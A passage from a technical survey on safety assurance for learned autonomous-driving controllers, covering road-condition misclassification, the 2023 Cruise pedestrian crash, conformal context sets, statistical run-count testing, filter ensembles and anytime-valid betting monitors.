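Misreading the road surface also makes the switching test unreliable, though the test otherwise holds for any learned controller. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, 37 metres from the obstacle, and the context model classifies the road as dry. The dry-road test requires a gap of 36.0 metres, so the car passes the test. The learned controller then keeps the car at that speed for one step, which leaves a gap of 35 metres.

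The car now fails the test and the fallback brakes as hard as it can. The test assumed 6 m/s², but the wet road allows only 3 m/s². The speed at the obstacle is

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 35} \approx 13.8 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 50 km/h. The fallback did exactly what its designers intended, and the selector called it at the moment the test prescribed. The car was already doomed 30 metres earlier, when the gap fell below the 67 metres it needed to stop.

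A safety filter with the dry-road barrier function fails in the same way. With $\alpha = 1$, it starts braking gently at 53.3 metres, which is earlier than the fallback but still too late. If the learned controller keeps trying to hold its speed, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

A fallback that uses the selector's context model shares its errors. If the fallback had its own grip sensor, and the sensor and the camera each missed a wet road in 5% of rainy runs, independently of each other, the selector and fallback would both be wrong in only 0.25% of rainy runs. With one context model, both are wrong in 5%. Proving the fallback's code correct doesn't change this, since the error is in its input.

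The car could detect the error by comparing its actual braking with the braking it commanded. After one step at full braking, its speed would be 19.7 m/s instead of the expected 19.4 m/s. By then the obstacle would be 33 metres away, but the car would need about 65 metres to stop. An earlier test with gentle braking would reveal little, because both roads easily allow braking at 1 m/s².

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

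A crash in San Francisco shows how a misread situation can trigger a manoeuvre that would be sensible elsewhere. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the accident as a side-impact collision, and the car then pulled over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

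Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified errors in the software's estimates of where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Because of these errors, the car moved on instead of making an emergency stop.

A recall of 950 Cruise vehicles addressed a defect in the collision detection subsystem. According to Cruise's description, quoted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the subsystem could make the car try to pull out of traffic after some collisions when it should have remained stationary. One such case was a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

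The robotaxi chose wrongly between two responses to a collision. It was not an ensemble of learned controllers of the kind discussed here, but the case is relevant because pulling over is itself a safety manoeuvre. The car should not have moved at all, so better control of the steering and brakes during the pullover would not have protected the woman. Engineers who verify a pull-over fallback would also have to verify the conditions under which the car may start it.

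### Roads that the context model does not know

A context model whose only labels are dry and wet must assign one of them to an icy road. Every term for ice in the sum over confusion rates then involves a controller chosen for a dry or wet road. More training on dry and wet scenes can't fix this. If the car can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice, it needs 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s, far more than even the wet-road test allows.

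The model may also leave out a variable instead of a whole category. Suppose a controller fails in 0.91% of rainy runs with worn tyres and 0.01% with good ones, and a tenth of the test runs used worn tyres. The measured violation probability is 0.1%, which is correct for the fleet as a whole but about a ninth of the true value for a car with worn tyres.

*SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) addresses changing and unfamiliar roads. Its verified fallback stores vehicle models for conditions such as dry, wet, snowy and icy roads, and selects one using the car's perception of its surroundings. An adaptive controller corrects for the remaining mismatch between the model and the car. The paper's first assumption is that the sensors "can accurately detect the driving environments". For roads with a stored model, this means assuming that the misreading in the obstacle example does not happen.

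For other roads, the system learns a new vehicle model from recent sensor data. It switches to this model when the car leaves its safety envelope or when the estimated uncertainty grows too large, so the switch doesn't depend on identifying the road correctly. The learning runs continuously alongside the controllers, because the car could lose control while collecting data if it started only after meeting unexpected conditions. Mao and colleagues also impose a minimum dwell time on the controllers and models.

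This is a reasonable way to handle a missing category, and the team tested it on AutoRally, a research vehicle platform. But its safety goal is to follow a target speed while limiting wheel slip. A car can do both on ice and still hit an obstacle if the target speed was too high for it to stop in the distance available.

A simpler option is to label unfamiliar input as unknown and call the fallback. The selector needs a separate measure of familiarity, because a classifier's probabilities add up to 100% over the categories it knows, and it may assign a high probability to "wet" on an icy road. The main drawback is false alarms. If the detector processes ten frames a second and wrongly flags 2% of them, it calls the fallback every 5 seconds on average. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to input that really is unfamiliar. The fallback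 must be safe when the road condition is unknown, so engineers have to design it for the worst conditions they are willing to consider.

### Designing for the worst context

Engineers can avoid depending on the context model by designing the fallback, the switching test and the filter for the lowest grip. If all three are based on braking at 3 m/s², it no longer matters whether the context model mistakes a wet road for a dry one.

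This restricts the car on every dry road. At 20 m/s, the switching test requires 70.0 metres, the same as with the gently braking fallback. On a blind bend with 25 metres of visible road, the highest permitted speed falls from 59 km/h to about 42 km/h. If the assumed worst road is ice with braking of 1 m/s², it falls to about 25 km/h.

The selector could be equally cautious and pick the controller with the lowest violation probability in its worst context. The crash rates assumed earlier were 2% on dry roads and 40% on wet roads for the dry controller, and 5% and 30% for the wet controller, so the selector would always pick the wet controller. Its regret on dry roads would be 3 percentage points, and there would be no reason to keep an ensemble.

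### Sets of possible contexts

Conformal prediction lets the car be cautious only when the context is unclear. The context model outputs a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true context with a chosen probability $1 - \alpha$.

Engineers first collect $n$ calibration scenes whose contexts they know and that they did not use for training. They give each scene a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true context, and use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score as a threshold. While the car is driving, the set $C$ includes every context whose score is at most the threshold.

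With 999 scenes and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore falls within the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time, which gives

$$\Pr(\xi \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This holds even for a poor context model, which simply produces larger sets. The selector can then look for the controller whose highest violation probability over $C$ is lowest, and call the fallback if that probability exceeds a limit $\tau$. If a controller's risk depends only on the true context, as in the sum over confusion rates, a learned controller that passes this rule adds at most

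$$\tau + \alpha$$

to the violation probability. The $\alpha$ covers the runs in which the set misses the true context, and the bound assumes that all of those fail. With $\tau = 0.1\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, it is 5.1%, which is far too high for a car. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1% takes at least 999 calibration scenes and makes the sets larger. A set that contains both "dry" and "wet" in most scenes brings back the cost of designing for the worst context.

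The guaranteed coverage is also an average over contexts, so it can hold even when coverage in one context is poor. Suppose 10% of the calibration scenes are wet, and the sets contain the true context in every dry scene but only half the wet ones. The overall coverage is then 95%, as promised. In a month when 40% of scenes are wet, it falls to 80%. The guarantee does not hold under such a change in the mix of scenes, which is called a distribution shift.

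Calibrating separately for each context would fix this example, but it requires enough scenes from each one. It would not help with conditions missing from the calibration data, such as a dirty lens or an icy road. The guarantee also covers only a single scene, whereas a drive involves thousands of decisions.

### Forecasting the context

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) combines conformal sets with forecasts of how the context will change. At the start of each run, a neural network summarises the traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the sensor noise as a list of numbers. A second network predicts this list for at least ten future runs, and conformal calibration puts an ellipsoid of plausible contexts around each prediction.

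A third network predicts a cautious lower limit for the car's clearance. Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a margin that grows with speed. The safety filter simulates many possible command sequences and keeps those with enough predicted clearance for the contexts in the ellipsoid, but it checks only a few points on the ellipsoid's boundary. If no sequence passes, a fallback takes over, for example by braking in the lane.

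The theorem states that the clearance stays above its limit for the next $n$ steps with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - nq,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the ellipsoid misses the true context and $q$ the chance, at any one step, that the clearance falls below its predicted lower limit. The proof adds up the chances of each kind of failure. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, the guarantee is 85%. Over 100 steps, the paper's bound on the chance of failure comes to 150%, which says nothing.

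The experiments were more encouraging. They simulated a car merging into traffic, with two standard learning algorithms and three random seeds for each. When the context changed between runs 30% of the time, the average collision rates were:

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | 17.52% |
| Fixed safety limit | 6.72% |
| Limit based on the current context | 2.74% |
| Limit based on a forecast, without conformal calibration | 2.03% |
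| Full method | 0.21% |

Calibration reduced the collision rate to about a tenth in this comparison. However, the paper does not report how often the ellipsoids contained the true context, so the improvement may simply come from wider safety margins.

The theorem requires ellipsoids that contain the true context, but the method calibrates them by comparing each forecast with the context that the first network later estimates. If that network always labels a certain kind of rain as dry, the forecasts can match its labels and produce high measured coverage even though the ellipsoids miss the true context. The context also stays fixed during each run, so the theorem does not cover a road that turns wet 50 metres before the obstacle.

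### Giving dangerous confusions more weight

Missing the rain is much worse than seeing rain on a dry road, and a selector can take this into account. In the example at the start, using the wrong controller in the rain costs 9.9 percentage points. Suppose that using the rain controller on a dry road raises the violation probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, a cost of 0.3 points. If $b$ is the probability of rain, the rain controller is the better choice when

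$$9.9\, b > 0.3\,(1 - b),$$

which is true for any $b$ above about 3%. The price is a cautious controller on many dry roads, and the calculation is only as good as the estimate of $b$.

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) uses unequal penalties to train a selector that chooses between three controllers for merging in front of or behind another car. All three use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. The simplest controller prepares for the other driver's worst behaviour, the second allows for the driver's reactions, and the most advanced also tries to find out whether the driver is cautious or aggressive.

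The selector is a neural network trained on more than 10,000 simulated situations to choose the simplest controller that performs nearly as well as the best one. The team wanted to penalize choosing a controller that is too simple more heavily than choosing one that is too complex. This protects performance in traffic rather than safety, because the simplest controller is also the most cautious. A selector designed for safety might need a heavier penalty for choosing a controller that is too complex.

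The printed formula also doesn't have the intended effect, because it multiplies each penalty by its controller's target value, which is zero for every wrong controller. Only the right controller's term remains, with a weight of 1, so the formula reduces to the ordinary training loss. The team's program may use a different version.

The selector picked the target controller 94.5% of the time. In 600 simulated merges, neither the switching system nor any controller on its own had a collision. One likely reason is that every controller plans with a minimum distance, so a wrong choice mostly made the merge slower. The selector used the most advanced controller in only 1.4% of steps, with almost the same driving performance. Average computing time fell from 1.148 s to 0.313 s per decision, but the simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 s, so a real car would need faster software.

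### Acting on a belief

Qi and colleagues' selector receives a belief, meaning a probability for each type of driver, along with the positions and speeds of the two cars. The system updates it with Bayes' rule. If $\theta$ is the driver's type and $u_t$ the acceleration that the car has just observed, then

$$b_t(\theta) \propto \Pr(u_t \mid \theta)\; b_{t-1}(\theta).$$

The most advanced controller can also act to gain information. In one simulated merge, it accelerated briefly, detected that the other driver was yielding, and went ahead. The simulated drivers followed the same two-type model that the update used, so no test included a driver who fitted neither type.

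Errors that persist across camera frames can make the system far too confident in its estimate of the road surface. Suppose a camera model is right in 95% of frames, whether the road is dry or wet, and the system initially assigns each condition a 50% probability. After three frames that look dry, Bayes' rule with independent errors gives a probability of about 0.015% that the road is wet. If the same glare affects all three frames, they contain no more information than one, and the probability should be 5%.

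A shield is a runtime check that blocks unsafe commands, like the switching test. A shield that acts on a belief would let a learned controller continue only if the tests for the different contexts pass with enough combined probability:

$$\sum_{\xi} b(\xi)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the test for } \xi \text{ passes}] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the obstacle example, at 20 m/s and 37 metres, the dry-road test passes and the wet-road test fails. With $\delta = 1\%$, the learned controller may continue only if the probability of a wet road is at most 1%. If it is higher, the car needs the full 70.0 metres, and a smaller $\delta$ makes the fallback intervene on more dry roads.

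This rule would have prevented the crash if the belief had been realistic, but it lacks the induction that makes the switching test strong. Suppose the belief in a wet road is 0.5% when the car is 40 metres away. One frame that looks wet raises it to about 9%, and the shield switches to the fallback. If the road is wet, the car has by then spent over a second needing more room than it has. A proof would have to allow for every belief that later frames could produce, which is much harder than tracking distance and speed.

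### A safety budget that adapts to traffic

In Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, the context can only make the safety limit stricter. The shield starts each run with a budget $B$ for the total safety cost over $T$ steps, where the cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road. If the car has used up $C_t$ by step $t$, the limit for the next action is

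$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g_t, \qquad 0 < g_t \le 1,$$

with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The factor $g_t$ falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at about 0.1 in light traffic. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit is 0.04. The shield replaces any action whose cost exceeds the limit with a less risky one.

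If the car underestimates the traffic, the limit can rise no higher than the budget alone allows. This is a sensible way to contain context errors, but the guarantee assumes that the car estimates the cost of each action accurately and always has an alternative within the limit. A cost based only on distance to the obstacle would still be misleading on the wet road, where a car 37 metres away can no longer stop in time.

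Across four simulated road layouts and four levels of variation in traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. This is weaker evidence that the shield copes with changing conditions than it first appears. In two of the layouts, the car without the shield had its lowest collision rate at the highest level of variation, so more variation did not always make driving harder. In the merging layout at that level, the shield lowered the rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs.

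## Testing the assembled system and watching its assumptions

A team can also test the complete car as a black box by running it many times and counting the violations. This treats the selector, controllers, context model and fallback as one system with a single violation probability $p$, averaged over the contexts in which the car drives.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose $N$ independent runs all end safely. If $p$ were above some value $p_0$, the chance of this result would be less than $(1-p_0)^N$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $p_0$, the team needs enough runs to push that chance down to 5%:

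$$(1 - p_0)^N \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p_0)}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.1\%$ the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 runs. For small $p_0$ the number is about $3/p_0$, so a limit of one violation per million runs requires about 3 million runs without a violation. The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

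If the team wants to tolerate up to $k$ failures, it needs

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p_0^{\,i}\, (1 - p_0)^{N-i} \le 0.05,$$

where the left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures when $p = p_0$. Tolerating failures takes more runs, but a good system is then less likely to fail the test through bad luck:

| Failures tolerated | Runs needed for $p_0 = 0.1\%$ | Chance that a system with $p = 0.01\%$ passes |
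|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 2,995 runs but adds 1,747 more after seeing one failure, hoping to pass under the second row, a system with $p$ exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing overall instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance more.

### What the count includes

The selector can switch controllers during these runs, so the count includes crashes caused by bad handovers. It also includes crashes caused by context errors, which occur as often as they do in the test distribution. The regret bound of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues does not cover either kind of crash, and the proofs for certified regions and switching tests assume the context is correct.

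As with conformal sets, the result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. It also provides little information about the rarer conditions. If 10% of the 2,995 runs are on wet roads and none of those roughly 300 runs fails, the test shows only that the violation probability on wet roads is at most 1%.

The runs must also be independent. Driving one route 2,995 times with the same simulated traffic gives little more information than driving it once. Simulated runs bound the probability of a violation in the simulator, and the probability on the road may be different.

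Finally, nobody may change the system afterwards. If engineers retrain the wet controller or raise the limit $\tau$, they have a new black box and must start counting again. The switching-test proof, by contrast, still holds after retraining.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues ran 500 test simulations for each method. Even if all 500 runs had been safe, they would only have shown that the violation probability was at most 0.6%. A system with a violation probability of 0.1% gets through 500 runs without a violation 61% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01% does so 95% of the time, so 500 safe runs would hardly distinguish them.

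A sample of that size works better for comparing systems that fail often. If 100 of 500 runs fail, the violation probability is at most about 23% with 95% confidence. If two methods each fail in roughly a fifth of their runs, a difference of about 5 percentage points or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

### An ensemble of safety filters

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) built a system from learned components that they could not verify, then tested the assembled system. In their simulation, a car overtakes a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The nominal controller, which normally drives the car, holds its speed and heading and does nothing to avoid the other vehicles.

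The safety filters are five neural networks that approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi value $V$, each with its own policy for avoiding a collision. They differ only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. A learned $V$ may be too optimistic, so the team compared it with what the policy really achieved from 10,000 simulated states. Conformal prediction turned the overestimates into a correction $\hat q_j$ for each network $j$, and the system uses the cautious value

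$$\underline{V}_j(x) = V_j(x) - \hat q_j.$$

The nominal controller keeps control as long as at least one of the five cautious values is positive for the next state. When none is, the system hands control to the policy with the highest value. Under the "single" strategy, that policy keeps control until the nominal controller may drive again. Under the "multiple" strategy, the system again picks the policy with the highest value at every step.

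This rule always uses the highest of the five values, so it relies on the most optimistic network. Each correction allows for an error in 6% of states, so at least one value could be too high in up to 30% of them. The multiple strategy also shares a gap with whole-run scores for controllers, because each value assumes that one policy stays in control.

Over 50 trials, the results were:

| System | Trials with a violation |
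|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | 46% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| Best single filter | 2% |
| Ensemble, single strategy | 6% |
| Ensemble, multiple strategy | 4% |

The filters clearly helped, but the last three rows represent only one, three and two failures, too few to rank them. Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching its best member, although it had one more failure. A better argument for the ensemble is that it did well despite containing the worst filter, which a team choosing a single filter might have picked by accident.

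The filter with the largest correction performed worst. It took over so early and so often that its policy had to act in states unlike those in its training, so the extra caution made the car less safe. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the team collected the calibration states with the uncorrected switching rule.

For this reason there is a second stage, which tests the finished system. The team runs it from $N$ random starting states and counts the $k$ runs with a violation. Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run as a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

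$$\Pr(\text{safe run}) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(N - k,\ k + 1).$$

For two failures in 50 runs, this distribution has a mean of 94% and a fifth percentile of 88%. The violation probability could therefore be as high as 12%, three times the observed rate of 4%. With 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the observed rate is the same, but the limit falls to about 5%.

The fifth percentile equals the bound that the binomial formula gives for $k$ failures. With no failures, it is the solution of $x^N = 0.05$, so 2,995 safe runs again give 99.9%. The published proof has a weak step because it sets the conformal error rate after counting the failures, whereas the standard theorem requires a rate chosen in advance. The binomial argument doesn't need that step, so the percentile is still a valid 95% bound.

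The certificate covers starting states drawn from the same distribution, in a simulation where the other vehicles never change speed. It would not hold around drivers who brake or swerve.

### What guarantee is achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that statistical guarantees of this kind are the realistic goal. They consider a promise that a learned component will never fail infeasible in practice. The environment is open, large networks are beyond the reach of verification tools, and testers find failures in them too easily for anyone to believe in a perfect one. The target they propose is

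$$\Pr(\text{error rate} \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta,$$

where the error rate refers to the inputs that the system meets in operation. The test with 2,995 runs has this form, with $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$.

They want engineers to analyse and test the whole system first, then examine each learned component in detail. To bound a component's error rate, they suggest running it alongside a monitor. The monitor records the network's internal features for past decisions and groups similar ones into boxes, some of good decisions and some of bad ones. It accepts a new decision that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. Engineers would then bound the error rate within each box and the share of future inputs that fall inside the known boxes.

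Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools they suggest for the first bound, needs a lot of data because it does not use the fact that errors are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points above the observed one takes about 1.5 million samples, and each box needs its own set.

The deterministic proofs are still useful despite this argument. The switching test guarantees safety with certainty as long as its assumptions hold, such as the road having the expected grip. If the assumptions fail in at most 0.1% of runs, the probability of a safety violation is also at most 0.1%. Showing by testing that they fail this rarely still takes 2,995 runs without a failed assumption. But a car may overestimate the grip many times before it hits anything, so checking for failed assumptions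 should reveal a problem sooner than counting crashes.

### Betting against an assumption

A car can keep checking its assumptions on the road, but each repeat of an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. An e-process, which is a running measure of evidence, avoids this problem. The car can check it after every observation, for as long as it drives, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays within a chosen limit.

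A monitor that tests an assumption is usually explained as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the assumption. The gambler can't expect to gain at the given odds if the assumption is true, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false. By Ville's inequality (1939), if the assumption holds, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm set to sound at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being triggered falsely, however long the drive.

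Suppose a safety proof assumes that the context model misreads the road in at most 5% of checks, whatever happened before, and that a separate grip sensor reveals the truth once a second. The monitor could multiply its wealth by 4.8 after each misreading and by 0.8 after each correct reading. This is a fair bet, because at a 5% error rate the expected factor is

$$0.05 \times 4.8 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 1.$$

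Two misreadings in a row raise the wealth to 23 and set off the alarm. If the true error rate is 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of about 0.31 per check, and the alarm comes after roughly ten checks. But if the rate is 10%, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.04 per check, so the monitor will probably miss a context model that is twice as bad as assumed. A smaller bet would eventually detect that fault but would react more slowly to a severe one.

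### Testing a model of the surroundings

The right bet depends on the fault, which nobody knows in advance, so a monitor has to learn how to bet during the drive. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) run 300 randomly chosen betting rules and average their wealth. Rules that suit the fault soon dominate the average. For an idealised version with infinitely many rules, Kurečka and colleagues prove that the gap between the logarithm of the average wealth and that of the best single rule's wealth grows only logarithmically with time.

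The assumption under test is a robust model, which gives a range for the probability of each possible next state. The false-alarm limit holds over an unbounded run for any behaviour within those ranges. Detection depends on the average growth $g$ of the logarithm per step, and takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{g} \text{ steps.}$$

One example is a walk along 13 cells, in which the model expects each intended move to succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. An unmodelled wind raises the figure to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a walker that mostly chooses left, the average times to an alarm were:

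| Monitor | Steps |
|---|---|
| Ideal monitor that knows the wind | 130 |
| Mixture of betting rules, using the walker's position | 350 |
| Older design that scores the model's predictions | 1,200 |
| Older design that learns each cell and action separately | 2,100 |

Because the wind is the same everywhere, the mixture can pool evidence from all the cells, which makes it faster. The design that scores predictions can miss a fault entirely if the walker chooses left and right equally often, because the errors in the two directions cancel out in the scores.

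Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on Markov chains and grid worlds. Whenever the model was correct, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Among runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, the mixture without position data missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for the older designs. None of the tests involved driving. The method also needs a finite list of possible observations, so engineers would first have to divide distances and speeds into ranges.

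### Testing a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a barrier certificate for systems with random disturbances. This certificate $B$ is low in safe states and at least 1 outside the safe set, unlike the barrier function $h$ of a safety filter. If its expected value never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value $B(x_0)$.

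A neural network that learned $B$ from examples may not meet that condition everywhere, so the monitor bets that $B$ will rise. It multiplies its wealth at each step by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,\bigl(B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_t \ge 0$ is the size of the bet. The monitor bets more when $B$ has been rising lately and nothing when it has been falling.

The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$ per run. The monitor may still miss an invalid certificate, and an alarm does not predict a crash. In one simulated system, noise that began partway through the run made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but the system never left the safe set. Conversely, under a valid certificate with $B(x_0) = 1\%$, up to one run in 100 can end badly without any evidence against the certificate.

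In another system the certificate was invalid from the start, and the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm threshold. Without intervention, 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

The team also tested a robot arm controlled by a large neural network that follows written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant force on the hand. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 left the permitted workspace. When an alarm locked the arm's brakes, only 19 did. None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm.

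Cao and colleagues got that result with a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which loosens the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold and the 10% limit, 40 runs left the workspace.

### When the alarm comes too late

A betting monitor needs several surprising observations to distinguish a fault from bad luck, and a dangerous situation may not last long enough to provide them. In some of the robot runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up.

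The car has even less time. If the road turns wet 80 metres before the obstacle, a car at 20 m/s must start braking within 13 metres. The monitor with the grip sensor needs at least two misreadings one second apart, and the car travels 20 metres between them. A monitor that updates at every control step would have about six steps, so its wealth would have to grow by 65% per step to reach 20 in time.

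Monitoring a whole fleet makes the delay longer. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 5% for each drive, 10,000 drives could produce 500 false alarms. The threshold would have to rise from 20 to 200,000 to keep the chance of even one false alarm across all those drives at 5%, and detection would take about four times as long at the same growth rate. Betting monitors therefore seem better suited to lasting faults, such as worn tyres or a badly calibrated camera, than to a sudden change in the road.

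A monitor can react earlier if it predicts danger directly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a violation within the next 20 or so steps, using a model with ranges of probabilities learned from simulated runs. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges, so it tends to err on the side of caution.

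These predictions depend on the quality of the model. Skurka and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the best possible ones if the model has the right set of states. When they left out some state variables in one test, the monitor underestimated the risk in some runs. A car could use both kinds of monitor, one to predict danger from the model and the other to test whether the model still matches what happens on the road.
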